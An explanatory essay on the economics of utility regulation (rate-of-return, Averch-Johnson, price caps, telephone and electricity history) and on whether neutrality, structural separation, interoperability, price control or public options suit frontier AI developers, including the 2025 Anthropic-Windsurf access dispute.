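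Three quarters of American gas and electricity customers still buy from investor-owned companies under this kind of regulation (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, 2025). Cities or customer cooperatives own the utilities that serve the rest.

### Setting prices from costs

Rate-of-return regulation, still the main method in the United States, sets prices to cover a company's approved costs plus a fair return on its approved investment. Jamison, in *Rate of Return Regulation*, gives the formula that commissions use. In slightly different notation, the revenue a company may collect in a year is

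R = E + d + T + sB,

where E is operating expenses, d is the year's depreciation, T is taxes and s is the allowed rate of return. B is the rate base, or net investment: the value of the assets that serve customers, minus the depreciation the company has already charged.

Suppose an electricity company has spent $15 billion on plants and lines and has charged $5 billion of depreciation so far, which leaves a rate base of $10 billion. It spends $1.5 billion a year on fuel, wages and repairs, charges $500 million for the year's depreciation and pays $200 million in tax. If the commission allows a return of 8 percent, the company may collect, in billions of dollars,

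1.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + (0.08 × 10) = 3.

If it expects to sell 20 billion kilowatt-hours, its average price will be 15 cents.

The company proposes these figures in a hearing called a rate case, and the commission decides which to accept. It can exclude spending it considers imprudent, or assets that are not "used and useful", such as surplus power lines to a neighborhood that needs only a few. The hardest figure to settle is the return on shareholders' money. A loan contract states the interest a company owes, but nobody can directly observe what return shareholders need to keep investing. The company and consumer advocates present rival estimates, and the commission has to choose a figure.

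Dunkle Werner and Jarvis examined four decades of rate cases and found that commissions had approved generous returns on equity. They compared these returns with estimates from the capital asset pricing model, a standard way to estimate the return investors require for a given risk. Over the past three decades, the approved returns were one to five percentage points higher than the estimates. The excess cost customers an average of about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the assumptions. Commissions also tended to round returns to whole numbers, even though one percentage point is worth $50 million a year on a $10 billion rate base half financed by shareholders.

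Timing is part of the explanation, because utilities asked for new rates soon after their cost of capital rose but kept the old rates when it fell.

### Why utilities invest too much

An allowed return above the cost of capital also leads a profit-seeking monopoly to use too much capital, as Averch and Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962).

Leave taxes and depreciation aside, and let the company use capital K, which costs r per dollar per year, and labor L, which costs w per worker. Its profit is

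π = R − wL − rK.

The commission limits what is left after paying workers to a fraction s of the capital:

(R − wL) / K ≤ s, with s greater than r.

An unregulated monopoly would earn more than this, so the limit binds and R − wL equals sK. Substituting into the first equation gives

π = (s − r)K.

Profit now depends only on how much capital the company has, so the company keeps adding capital as long as customers will pay enough to cover the allowed return.

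Maximizing profit under the limit shows how far the company goes. It hires workers until one more adds only w to revenue, as any firm would. But it buys capital until one more dollar of it adds only

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

to revenue, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the limit affects profit. This is less than r, the true cost of the capital. The company therefore uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require.

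For example, suppose a regulated company pays 8 percent a year for capital and is allowed to earn 10 percent on it, and a $100 million machine would save $5 million a year in wages. A company trying to minimize costs would not buy the machine, because financing it would cost $8 million a year. The regulated company makes an extra $2 million a year by buying it, because its allowed return rises by $10 million. Its customers pay $10 million more a year for capital and $5 million less for labor.

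In the model, when a commission lowers the allowed return s toward the cost of capital r, the company adds more capital, because it stays within the limit by spreading the same earnings over a larger base. When s equals r, it has no reason to prefer an efficient mix of capital and labor to any other. The lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* list the idea that moving s closer to r cures the problem among common misunderstandings.

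Economists have had trouble finding the effect in practice. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists four studies from the 1970s that found excess capital in electric utilities, but later reviewers considered the evidence weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) report that utilities hold 2 to 4 percent more capital when their allowed return on equity is one percentage point higher. This supports the idea that utilities buy more of whatever earns them a premium, but it conflicts with one prediction of the textbook model, that a higher allowed return leads to less capital. A likely reason is that real commissions reset prices to give approved investments their return, so a higher premium makes each new investment more attractive.

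Over-investment is also a smaller problem than its fame suggests. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis attribute most of the $7 billion to excessive returns on capital that utilities would have owned anyway. The economists William Baumol and Alvin Klevorick suggested in 1970 that other defects of regulation might be much larger problems than over-investment, according to Primeaux and Nelson's *The Rate of Return, Rate Base Methods, and the Regulatory Constraint* (1978).

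One defect of rate regulation is that managers have little reason to cut costs if the commission lets the company pass every cost on to customers. Slow hearings help a little, because a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the commission next sets its rates.

### Price caps

A price cap makes that delay deliberate. The regulator sets a ceiling for several years, typically lets it rise with inflation, and subtracts a percentage X for the productivity growth it expects:

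new price = old price × (1 + inflation − X).

A price cap limits annual price increases to inflation minus X, a percentage set by the regulator. With inflation at 3 percent and X at 4 percent, a monthly telephone bill of $30 would fall to $29.70. Britain introduced this formula when it privatized its national telephone company in 1984. Three years later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, called rate-of-return regulation of American telephone companies outmoded and unneeded (NTIA 1987). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved AT&T to price caps in 1989 and the largest local companies in 1991.

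Under a cap, the company in the earlier example would not buy the $100 million machine, because it would pay $8 million a year for the capital to save $5 million in wages and would collect nothing extra from its customers. A company that finds a cheaper way to work keeps the whole saving until the next review.

The cure is incomplete because the regulator has to choose the cap without knowing how low the company's costs could be. If it guesses too low, the company may go bankrupt, so it has to leave a margin, and a company with naturally low costs keeps that margin as profit. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, explains that paying a company's actual costs has the opposite merits: it leaves no excess profit, but managers gain nothing from their efforts. The best rule usually lies between the two. If C is the company's actual cost, the regulator can allow revenue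 of

a + (1 − b)C,

where a is a fixed sum and b is the share of any saving that the company keeps. A pure price cap sets b at 1, and pure cost recovery sets it at 0. With b at one half, a company that cuts costs by $100 million keeps $50 million and its customers get the rest.

Price caps also need much of the accounting they were supposed to replace, because the regulator has to review costs when it resets the cap. A company that expects this may postpone savings, or invest heavily just before the review. Joskow stresses that good audits and reliable accounts matter under both systems.

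Price caps also give companies a reason to let quality fall. When the price is fixed, every dollar a company saves on repair crews is a dollar of profit, and customers who wait a week for a repair cannot switch to another supplier. Under rate-of-return regulation, the company could have recovered the cost of those crews. A regulator that adopts a price cap therefore has to set quality standards or lower the cap when service gets worse.

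The evidence on service quality in American telephony is mixed. Abel (2000) surveyed studies of state price caps and concluded that the caps were associated with lower prices, higher productivity and more modern networks. Customers complained less often but waited longer for repairs. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, found a similar pattern in data from 1991 to 2002, covering price caps and plans that shared earnings with customers. Companies installed new lines faster and had fewer faults, but they missed more appointments and took longer to fix faults. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because new equipment both prevents faults and saves labor, while quick repairs require staff on call.

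Competition seems to have strengthened the incentive to cut costs. *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) examined state data from 1986 to 1999 and found lower costs under price caps only where local competition was intense enough.

The record in electricity is less encouraging. Cronin's *Service Quality Regulation* found that Ontario's local networks had become less reliable since the province adopted incentive regulation, and that reliability fell further in each three-year period from 2000 to 2008. Some distributors appear to have used their worsening record to justify easier targets.

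### Telephones: from common carriage to leased networks

American telephone companies also had duties as common carriers. A common carrier has to serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Courts had long applied this duty to ferries and railroads, and Congress extended it to telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 made the new FCC responsible for enforcing it. Carriers had to publish their prices and charge every customer those prices, so AT&T could not quietly give one business a better rate than its competitor.

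This duty became harder to enforce when carriers began to compete with their own customers. In the 1960s, companies started selling computing over telephone lines. A telephone company that entered this business could record some of its computing costs as telephone costs and recover them from households that had no other carrier, or it could give rival computing firms worse lines. Averch and Johnson had predicted something similar with a model in which a regulated company gains by expanding into other regulated markets, even at a loss, and may drive out rivals with lower costs.

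In 1971 the FCC ruled that larger carriers could offer data processing only through separate affiliates. In 1980 it drew a new line between "basic" transmission, which remained a common-carrier service, and "enhanced" services, which processed the customer's information and were free of price regulation. AT&T still had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary. This requirement was milder than full structural separation because the same shareholders could own both businesses. In 1986 the FCC decided that the costs of separate subsidiaries outweighed the benefits, and began to replace them with accounting rules and a duty to give rivals comparable connections.

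Early internet providers counted as enhanced services, so they could use telephone lines on regulated terms without becoming regulated carriers themselves. It is hard to tell how much this helped the internet grow, because the rule applied nationwide from the start and left no region for comparison.

The break-up of AT&T was a full structural separation. Under a 1982 agreement with the Justice Department, AT&T gave up its local networks, and seven regional companies took them over in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The aim was to separate the local wires, which were a natural monopoly, from the businesses where rivals could compete. The regional companies had to connect AT&T's long-distance competitors as well as AT&T, and they had no long-distance business of their own to favor.

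Long-distance service became much cheaper after the break-up of AT&T, which McNish counts as a success. He also cites the economist Robert Crandall, who argues that an interconnection rule would have brought similar savings without a break-up. Productivity in equipment manufacturing also rose substantially, mainly because production moved from less productive plants to better ones. This finding comes from a study by Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes of plants from 1974 to 1987, which Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram summarize in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*

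Congress then tried to bring competition to local telephone service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required incumbents to lease parts of their networks to rivals, including the lines into customers' houses and the switches that routed calls. The FCC based lease prices on what each part would cost in an efficient network using current technology, rather than on what the incumbent had spent.

No lease price could satisfy everyone. Suppose a new line costs $20 a month to build and maintain. At a lease price of $15, a rival will never build its own line, and the incumbent loses $5 a month on every new line it has to share. At $25, the rival can't match the incumbent's retail price and stays out. The right price is close to the true cost, but the incumbent knows that cost best and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) counts more than 100 FCC rulemakings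 and other actions to carry out the Act.

The new entrants' share of local lines rose from about 4 percent at the end of 1999 to about 18 percent at the end of 2004, by the FCC's count. But they leased or resold most of those lines, so their business depended on the rules that gave them access. In 2004 a federal court overturned the requirement that incumbents lease them switches to serve households, and the FCC then dropped it. AT&T, one of the largest users of leased lines, stopped seeking new household customers that year.

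McNish concludes that the leasing rules brought few practical benefits, citing a five-country study by Jerry Hausman and Gregory Sidak. Market share alone could not show whether the rules worked, because rivals that leased lines may have both pushed prices down and discouraged investment in new lines. More durable competition came from cable and mobile companies, which owned their connections to customers. Meanwhile, the old monopoly partly reassembled when one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T in 2005, took its name, and bought another regional company the following year.

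### Electricity: from state commissions to wholesale markets

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested whether commissions kept electricity prices down, which economists had taken for granted. About a third of the states still had no electricity regulation in the early 1920s, so they could compare prices in states with and without it. After allowing for differences in income, urbanization, fuel prices and access to cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices were less than 5 percent lower in regulated states, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Stigler and Friedland thought customers and investors could move elsewhere too easily for regulators to have much effect.

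Stigler and Friedland's estimate of regulation's effect was small because of two errors. The economist Sam Peltzman reports in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small. They also used common logarithms where natural ones were needed, which reduced it further. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and increased output by more than half.

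Even the corrected estimate is too statistically weak to establish that regulation worked. The original study helped persuade a generation of economists to doubt regulation's benefits, but it was never good evidence that regulation had failed. Comparing states at a single time also makes it hard to separate the effect of commissions from the effect of whatever led some states to create them.

By the 1990s reformers wanted to bring competition to electricity, as the break-up of AT&T had done for telephones. Utilities had generated, carried and sold power, but the reformers believed that only the wires were a natural monopoly and that power plants could compete. California, Texas and many states in the Northeast and Midwest restructured their industries on that basis, while most other states kept traditional utilities.

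Competition made power plants somewhat more efficient. Fabrizio and colleagues followed fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999 and measured the labor and other nonfuel spending each needed for a given output. Plants in restructuring states reduced these costs by 3 to 5 percent compared with other investor-owned plants, and by 6 to 12 percent compared with plants owned by governments and cooperatives. The first figure may be too low, because every state had begun to consider restructuring by 1998 and investor-owned plants elsewhere may have cut costs in preparation. The second comparison largely avoids this problem because public plants were mostly insulated from the reforms, but they differ from private plants in other ways.

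These savings exclude fuel, so the percentage effect on total cost was smaller. The study period also ends before competition had much time to change what companies built, and Fabrizio and colleagues expected larger savings from those changes.

Restructuring electricity was harder than breaking up AT&T. The amount of electricity entering a network has to match the amount leaving it at every instant, and prices adjust too slowly to ensure this. A traditional utility kept the network in balance by controlling its own plants. The restructured states had to create independent system operators, quasi-public bodies that run auctions among generators but can also order plants to start or stop. McNish notes that states with traditional utilities have lower prices, but many states restructured because their electricity was already expensive, so the difference does not show that restructuring raised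 prices. He also blames the new systems for avoidable crises in California in 2001 and Texas in 2021. He concludes more broadly that policymakers are not very good at predicting which parts of an industry are natural monopolies.

Rules for reliability developed separately from rules for prices. After a large blackout in 1965, utilities formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards. On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room. The failure spread and left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Investigators from the two countries found that the utility had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to penalize it.

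Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in 2005, and enforcement began in June 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts each standard with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves it or sends it back. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The standards cover large power plants and the high-voltage grid, while states remain responsible for local lines. Many of the requirements are easy to check, such as the minimum distance between a line and nearby trees. The system still depends on someone anticipating the danger. When plants froze in Texas in 2021, no mandatory standard yet required their owners to prepare them for extreme cold.

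### Auctioning the monopoly

The economist Harold Demsetz doubted that a natural monopoly needed a commission to set its prices. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), he argued that even if only one company can serve a market cheaply, several can compete for the right to serve it. A city can award the franchise to the bidder that promises customers the lowest price.

Suppose a local network costs $60 million a year, and serving each of 200,000 households costs another $100. The average cost is $300 + $100 = $400 per household. If one company offers to charge $450, another can offer $440 and still make a profit, so the bids should fall toward $400. The winner has no rivals in the market but earns no monopoly profit, and the city never has to audit its costs or decide on a fair return.

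Auctioning a franchise requires several capable bidders who do not collude, and a contract that says what the winner must deliver. In 1976, the economist Oliver Williamson used cable television in Oakland, California, to show how much can go wrong after the auction. The lowest bidder won the franchise in 1970, but construction ran late and cost more than expected. The company asked for easier terms, and the city renegotiated because replacing it would have been slow and expensive.

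The same problem returns when the franchise expires. The incumbent already owns the network and knows what it costs to run, so a challenger has to build a duplicate or buy the old one at a price somebody must set. A short franchise discourages investment in equipment that lasts for decades, but a long one requires rules for adjusting prices and quality as circumstances change, and city officials to apply them, much like the commission Demsetz hoped to avoid. Auctions and commissions both worked best where technology was stable, output was measurable and customers were local. Frontier AI technology changes rapidly, the quality of its output is hard to measure, and its developers have customers around the world.

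## What would utility rules require of an AI developer?

Few advocates of treating AI as a utility want a commission to approve the price of every answer. Utility law has other tools, and Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers never applied the same rules to every industry. For AI, lawmakers would have to choose which layer of the supply chain to regulate and which tool suits it. He also notes that much of this law protects businesses from other businesses, such as shippers who depended on a single railroad. A start-up whose product runs on another company's model is in a similar position.

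Narechania and Sitaraman matched tools to layers in 2024:

| Layer | Rules they suggest |
|---|---|
| Chips | Neutrality, at least while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Separation from models and applications; neutrality, with published prices; easier switching between clouds; a public option or a cooperative |
| Models | Neutrality for customers who use an API; a common API; shared training on users' data; cooperatives owned by users |

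They aim these rules at the lower layers in order to help the many companies that make applications.

### Neutrality

Under a neutrality rule, a developer could keep all its businesses and set its own prices, but it would have to treat outside customers as well as it treats its own products and partners. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) give the most detailed version in *AI Neutrality*, which includes the text of a draft statute. They want Congress to pass it because they consider the alternatives weaker. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could write a similar rule, but developers would challenge it in court. An antitrust judgment would bind one developer at a time, and voluntary promises rarely hold without political pressure.

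Ramzanali and Rajan worry about conflicts of interest. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, invested in Harvey, a company whose legal software runs partly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI gains if Harvey beats other legal start-ups that buy the same models, and they see no law that would stop OpenAI from giving Harvey better service.

The core of the draft is a general conduct rule modeled on the Communications Act of 1934. A developer could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers in price or service. Service includes access, speed, reliability, request limits, and the model versions a customer may use. The rule would cover customers that the developer owns, invests in or partners with, as well as customers that have invested in the developer. For example, OpenAI could not give Harvey a new model a month before Harvey's competitors got it. It could still charge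 more for faster service if it offered the same terms to everyone in the same position.

The draft also bans some practices outright. A developer could not require customers to buy an unrelated product along with a model, or charge them for switching to another model or using several at once. It could not favor its own affiliates when computing power ran short. It also could not use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with that application. This last ban matters because a developer handles every request its customers send, so it can learn which features of their products are popular.

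A developer would have to publish all its prices, including discounts and free trials, along with its policies on refusing service and on who gets priority. Telephone companies had a similar duty, which let customers see whether their competitors were getting a better deal. But in a market with three leading sellers, published prices also let each seller see at once when another cuts its price and match the cut, so none gains much by cutting first.

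The exceptions let a developer refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on American sanctions, export-control or national security lists. They also let it comply with other laws and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. In this last exception, Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean that the rule should not stop developers from protecting against malicious activity, but their wording literally means that developers don't have to. Congress would need to fix the wording, because a developer's freedom to turn away customers it suspects of planning misuse depends on it.

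The draft's scope also needs work. It applies to anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, with no minimum size or market share. It defines a foundation model as any component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs, which would include a spam filter. A narrower definition would be easy to write, but deciding whether to require market power is harder. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. None had a majority, but Ramzanali and Rajan argue that even a few months of dominance can do lasting harm when early advantages compound quickly.

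### Anthropic and Windsurf

Their main example is a dispute from 2025. Windsurf makes a coding agent, an application that writes and edits software on request, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025, Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models.

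Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told a conference that Anthropic wanted to serve customers who would keep working with it, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point to a possible motive that Anthropic did not mention, which is that it sells a coding agent, Claude Code, that competes with Windsurf.

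Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped the cutoff. The rule would clearly have covered Anthropic, which sells models through an API, and access is one of the services it protects. But the general rule applies only to customers who are similarly situated, and Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its chief competitor is not in the same situation as an independent one. The draft lists ties between developer and customer that cannot justify special treatment, but it does not mention a customer's ties to the developer's rival.

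Windsurf would have had good replies. A separate clause bans any "undue or unreasonable preference", whether or not the customers are alike. OpenAI also did not own Windsurf when Anthropic dropped it, and the purchase later fell through. A court might well find it unreasonable to drop a customer because of a press report about a merger.

The capacity argument would probably have served Anthropic worse. The draft specifically forbids a developer to favor its partners when computing power is scarce. If Anthropic gave Windsurf's share to its partners or to Claude Code, it would have broken this ban even if the shortage was real. But Anthropic may have used "partnerships" to mean only long-term customers, in which case the general rule would apply instead. Anthropic could have handled a shortage neutrally by cutting every coding company's limits by the same percentage, or by following a priority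 rule published in advance. None of the draft's exceptions would have helped, because Windsurf was not on a government list and neither of Anthropic's public explanations mentioned fraud or a security threat.

Winning a complaint might not have kept Windsurf's customers from leaving, because some switched to competitors soon after the cutoff and an agency can take months to decide. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement details open, suggesting the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission, perhaps with lawsuits by states and injured companies. Their draft contains no minimum notice period. A requirement of 90 days' notice would have given Windsurf time to move its users to other models, without anyone having to decide whether Anthropic's reasons were fair.

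Windsurf survived anyway. After the OpenAI deal collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire its leaders and license its technology, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf's users could choose among more than 20 models, and the default was again based on Claude. The episode is good evidence that a developer can suddenly withdraw a model from a competitor, but weaker evidence that an application maker depends on any one developer to survive. Anthropic went further in January 2026, when it reportedly blocked Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude through Cursor, the largest independent coding agent. The draft might cover that case too, even though xAI was the customer of Anthropic's customer, because it forbids discrimination "directly or indirectly".

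Regulators would find it harder to police how a developer treats its own applications than to police a refusal of service. Suppose it costs a developer $10 a month to run its model for one programmer. The developer sells its own coding agent for $20 a month and charges every coding company, including its own coding division, $30 a month for the model. The developer looks neutral because everyone pays the same price. Its coding division loses $10 per user on paper, but the company as a whole makes $10 per user. An independent rival that paid $30 and matched the retail price would actually lose $10 per user. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare the developer's wholesale and retail prices and audit the costs of turning the model into a finished application.

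### Structural separation

Separation would remove the incentive for that kind of pricing, because an independent coding company has no parent to cover its losses. Narechania and Sitaraman also think separation is easier to enforce than neutrality. Their example is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred railroads from carrying goods from companies they had a stake in. Officials enforcing such a law need only find out which businesses a company is in, whereas under a neutrality rule they have to monitor prices and service or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

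Narechania and Sitaraman would put the main boundary between cloud computing and the layers above it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would sell computing power to any customer and could not own models or applications. A separated cloud company could still favor some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add a neutrality rule. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, is more cautious about the cloud and would use neutrality and interoperability rules there, and separation if necessary.

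The idea has reached Congress, where Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district is home to Amazon's headquarters, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026. The framework is not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked on December 1, said Amazon's cloud division would have to choose between the two and sell one. The Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929.

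Besides keeping AI companies out of the cloud business, Jayapal's framework would bar them from running search engines or social networks, owning retailers or banks, or holding shares in one another. Google would have to give up either its Gemini models or both its search engine and its cloud business. The framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many other businesses it would cover.

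The greatest harm would probably be to investment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have done the same for OpenAI. These suppliers have been willing to fund years of losses, partly because a successful developer buys more of their chips and computing power. If they had to sell their stakes and could buy no more, developers would depend on investors who lack that reason to wait for profits. Companies that design chips, data centers and models together would also lose whatever they save by doing so.

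A boundary below the model layer would not have helped Windsurf, because its conflict with Anthropic was between an application maker and a model developer. Preventing that conflict through separation would require Anthropic to sell off Claude Code and OpenAI to sell off ChatGPT. Regulators would then have to decide where a model ends and an application begins. A model that searches the web, runs code and remembers earlier conversations does much of what customers used to buy from application makers. Telephone regulators had similar trouble separating basic transmission from data processing, though that boundary shifted more slowly.

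### Interoperability

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. American telephone companies, for example, must let customers keep their numbers when they change providers. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that all developers would accept requests in the same format. A company could then move its application from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting the code that calls the model.

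Common formats would cost developers little, but they would remove only some of the work of switching. Two models may answer the same request differently, so a hospital that has spent months testing instructions for one model would have to test them again on another, even if both used the same format. Common formats would help most with simple, interchangeable tasks, where customers can already switch fairly easily. Narechania and Sitaraman want similar standards for the cloud, so that a developer could train a model on one company's computers and run it on another's.

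Their other, more demanding proposal would legally require competitors to use federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model without handing over their data. Each company trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them. No single developer could then keep all the benefit of its users' data. Developers might also have to share their tools for removing duplicates and personal information.

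The case for mandatory sharing was stronger in 2024, before reinforcement learning made users' data less of an advantage. Mandatory sharing would also require developers to agree on a common model design, one of the main things they compete on.

### Price control

Fewer detailed proposals address price control. Narechania and Sitaraman include it among the tools of utility law, but for AI they emphasize equal, public prices more than government-set ones. In *Jacobin* in 2025, Matt Huber and Holly Buck went further and suggested forcing large AI systems to offer "reasonable rates and access" (quoted in Ramzanali and Rajan). Under the traditional American method of setting rates, a commission would add up the developer's operating expenses, depreciation, taxes and a return on its investment.

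Take an imaginary developer that paid $50 billion for chips and servers two years ago. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and the remaining investment is $30 billion. Suppose that electricity, staff and other expenses cost $4.5 billion, taxes come to $500 million and the commission allows a 10 percent return. The developer may then collect, in billions of dollars,

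4.5 + 10 + 0.5 + (0.10 × 30) = 18.

Depreciation makes up more than half of the total. For an electricity company whose plants and lines last 30 years, it might be a sixth. An electricity commission can misjudge the life of a power line by several years without changing bills much, but a similar mistake by an AI commission would have a much larger effect. If it assumed that the chips last three years instead of five, this developer would be entitled to about $23 billion this year instead of $18 billion. If it assumed five years but much better chips made the old ones uncompetitive after three, $20 billion of the original cost would remain unpaid. The commission would then have to charge customers for obsolete equipment or impose the loss on investors.

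A developer could charge the approved price only if its customers had no other supplier. Otherwise, a competitor with newer chips could offer a lower price and take them away. An electric utility avoids this because its territory is closed to rivals.

The commission would also have to decide what unit to price. Dividing $18 billion by an expected 3.6 quadrillion tokens gives a price of $5 per million tokens. But the number of tokens needed for a given task changes from one model to the next, while a kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy. Suppose a programming task takes the current model a million tokens and so costs $5. A better model finishes the task with 400,000 tokens, and its developer wants to charge $8 per million. The task would cost $3.20, which is 36% less, but a limit of $5 per million tokens would forbid the sale. A developer could also raise its customers' bills without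 breaking the limit by releasing a wordier model. If that model used 1.5 million tokens, the same task would cost $7.50.

The commission might try to price completed tasks instead. It would then need a standard set of tasks and a way to grade the results, and it would have to revise both with almost every release. Developers would have a strong reason to train their models on whatever the commission tested. A developer could also lower quality without announcing it, for example by having a model use less computing power on each answer.

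A price cap would avoid the yearly review of costs, but it requires a forecast of how fast costs will fall. The OECD's quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. Suppose costs keep halving every year, prices start at cost and there is no inflation. If the regulator required price cuts of 30 percent a year, then after three years the cap would be almost three times the developer's costs, too high to protect customers. If it required cuts of 60 percent, the cap would be about half of costs, and the developer would have to stop selling or ask for relief. Telephone regulators faced the same problem, but they usually chose between figures only a few percentage points apart.

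Paying a return on investment would also reward developers for buying computing power, through the Averch–Johnson effect. If the allowed return were two percentage points above what investors require, another $10 billion of chips would bring shareholders an extra $200 million a year at first. This incentive would be harder to control in AI than in electricity. A commission can identify an unneeded power line more easily than unneeded chips, because a developer can always use spare chips to train another model. This is a particular concern for people who want AI development to slow down, since the rule would reward developers for building larger data centers.

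The incentive would depend on whether the developer owns its chips. Under the usual formula, a company may recover rent as an operating expense but earns no return on it. A developer that rents from a cloud provider would therefore have a reason to buy its own equipment. If the law also separated models from infrastructure, the developer could not buy that equipment, and regulators would have very little investment on which to calculate a fair return. Congress therefore could not simply combine structural separation with traditional rate regulation of models.

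Finally, a commission would have to decide whether current customers should pay for developing future models. If a developer spent $2 billion on an experiment that failed, the commission would have to judge whether the risk had been reasonable. If it approved most research spending, price control might raise prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each lost billions of dollars by spending more than their customers pay.

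### Would utility rules slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib argue that utility regulation would be a disaster for AI even if the industry turned out to be a natural monopoly. They define utility regulation as a system in which the government accepts one dominant company and controls its price and quality. The government would then have to decide what counts as a good model, either by setting standards for the company or by asking for bids to meet a specification. They doubt that officials would choose well, but their main point is that nobody can, because leading researchers disagree deeply about how to make further progress. They argue that the way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets and accept that most of the money will be wasted.

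In mid-2024, a utility commission that judged budgets by past practice would probably have approved spending on more text and larger models. Within months, reinforcement learning had become the most important source of progress. A developer that needed permission to change course would have lost time, and if only one developer had been approved, no rival could have tried the new method first.

This argument is strong against price control and an official monopoly, but it does not apply to most of what Narechania and Sitaraman propose. Neutrality and separation rules do not set prices or quality levels, or limit the number of developers. Goldstein and Salib accept that measures designed to increase competition are compatible with their analysis. Narechania and Sitaraman expect neutrality to increase innovation among application makers, who could invest in a product without fearing that their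 supplier would cut them off once the product succeeded.

These rules could still reduce innovation somewhat. If a developer can't favor its own applications, the best model is worth less to it, so it has less reason to spend billions building one. The size of this effect depends on how much of its profit comes from applications, which only developers' accounts would show.

Neutrality can also lead back to price control. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a right of access is of little use if the owner can charge a prohibitive price, and that regulators have sometimes set prices for this reason. A developer that wanted to get rid of competing coding companies could charge them all the same very high price. A regulator would then have to accept that price or decide what a reasonable one would be, and deciding would bring back the problems of depreciation and tokens. Neutrality rules can work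 without price control only while customers have a choice of developers. In such a market they would still protect individual companies from sudden refusals like the one Windsurf faced, but competition would have to keep overall prices down.

### Public options and public ownership

Governments could also sell AI services themselves. This public option would give customers another choice, so a private company that raised its prices too far would lose business to it. Narechania and Sitaraman think that competition also improves the public service. They cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's garbage collectors became more efficient after private collectors began to compete with them. The study is not evidence that a public service restrains private prices.

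For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman mainly have a public cloud in mind. In 2023 Japan's industry ministry was planning a supercomputer whose capacity AI companies could use. The American proposal for a National AI Research Resource is more ambiguous, because the government might only buy computing power from existing cloud companies and pass it on to researchers. Narechania and Sitaraman object that this would strengthen the companies a public option should compete with.

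Others want the government to offer models too. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants a public model alongside corporate ones as a counterweight (*Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, 2024). *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) combines public provision with utility-style regulation. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), a November plan for the Democratic Party, includes fair and universal access to AI among its aims.

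Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government developer could keep up with private companies. Private investment is already enormous, and Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million to leave its competitors. A public developer would have to match such offers, and because chips and engineers are scarce, it might only divert them from private companies. Goldstein and Salib would support a government project with a specific goal that the market neglects.

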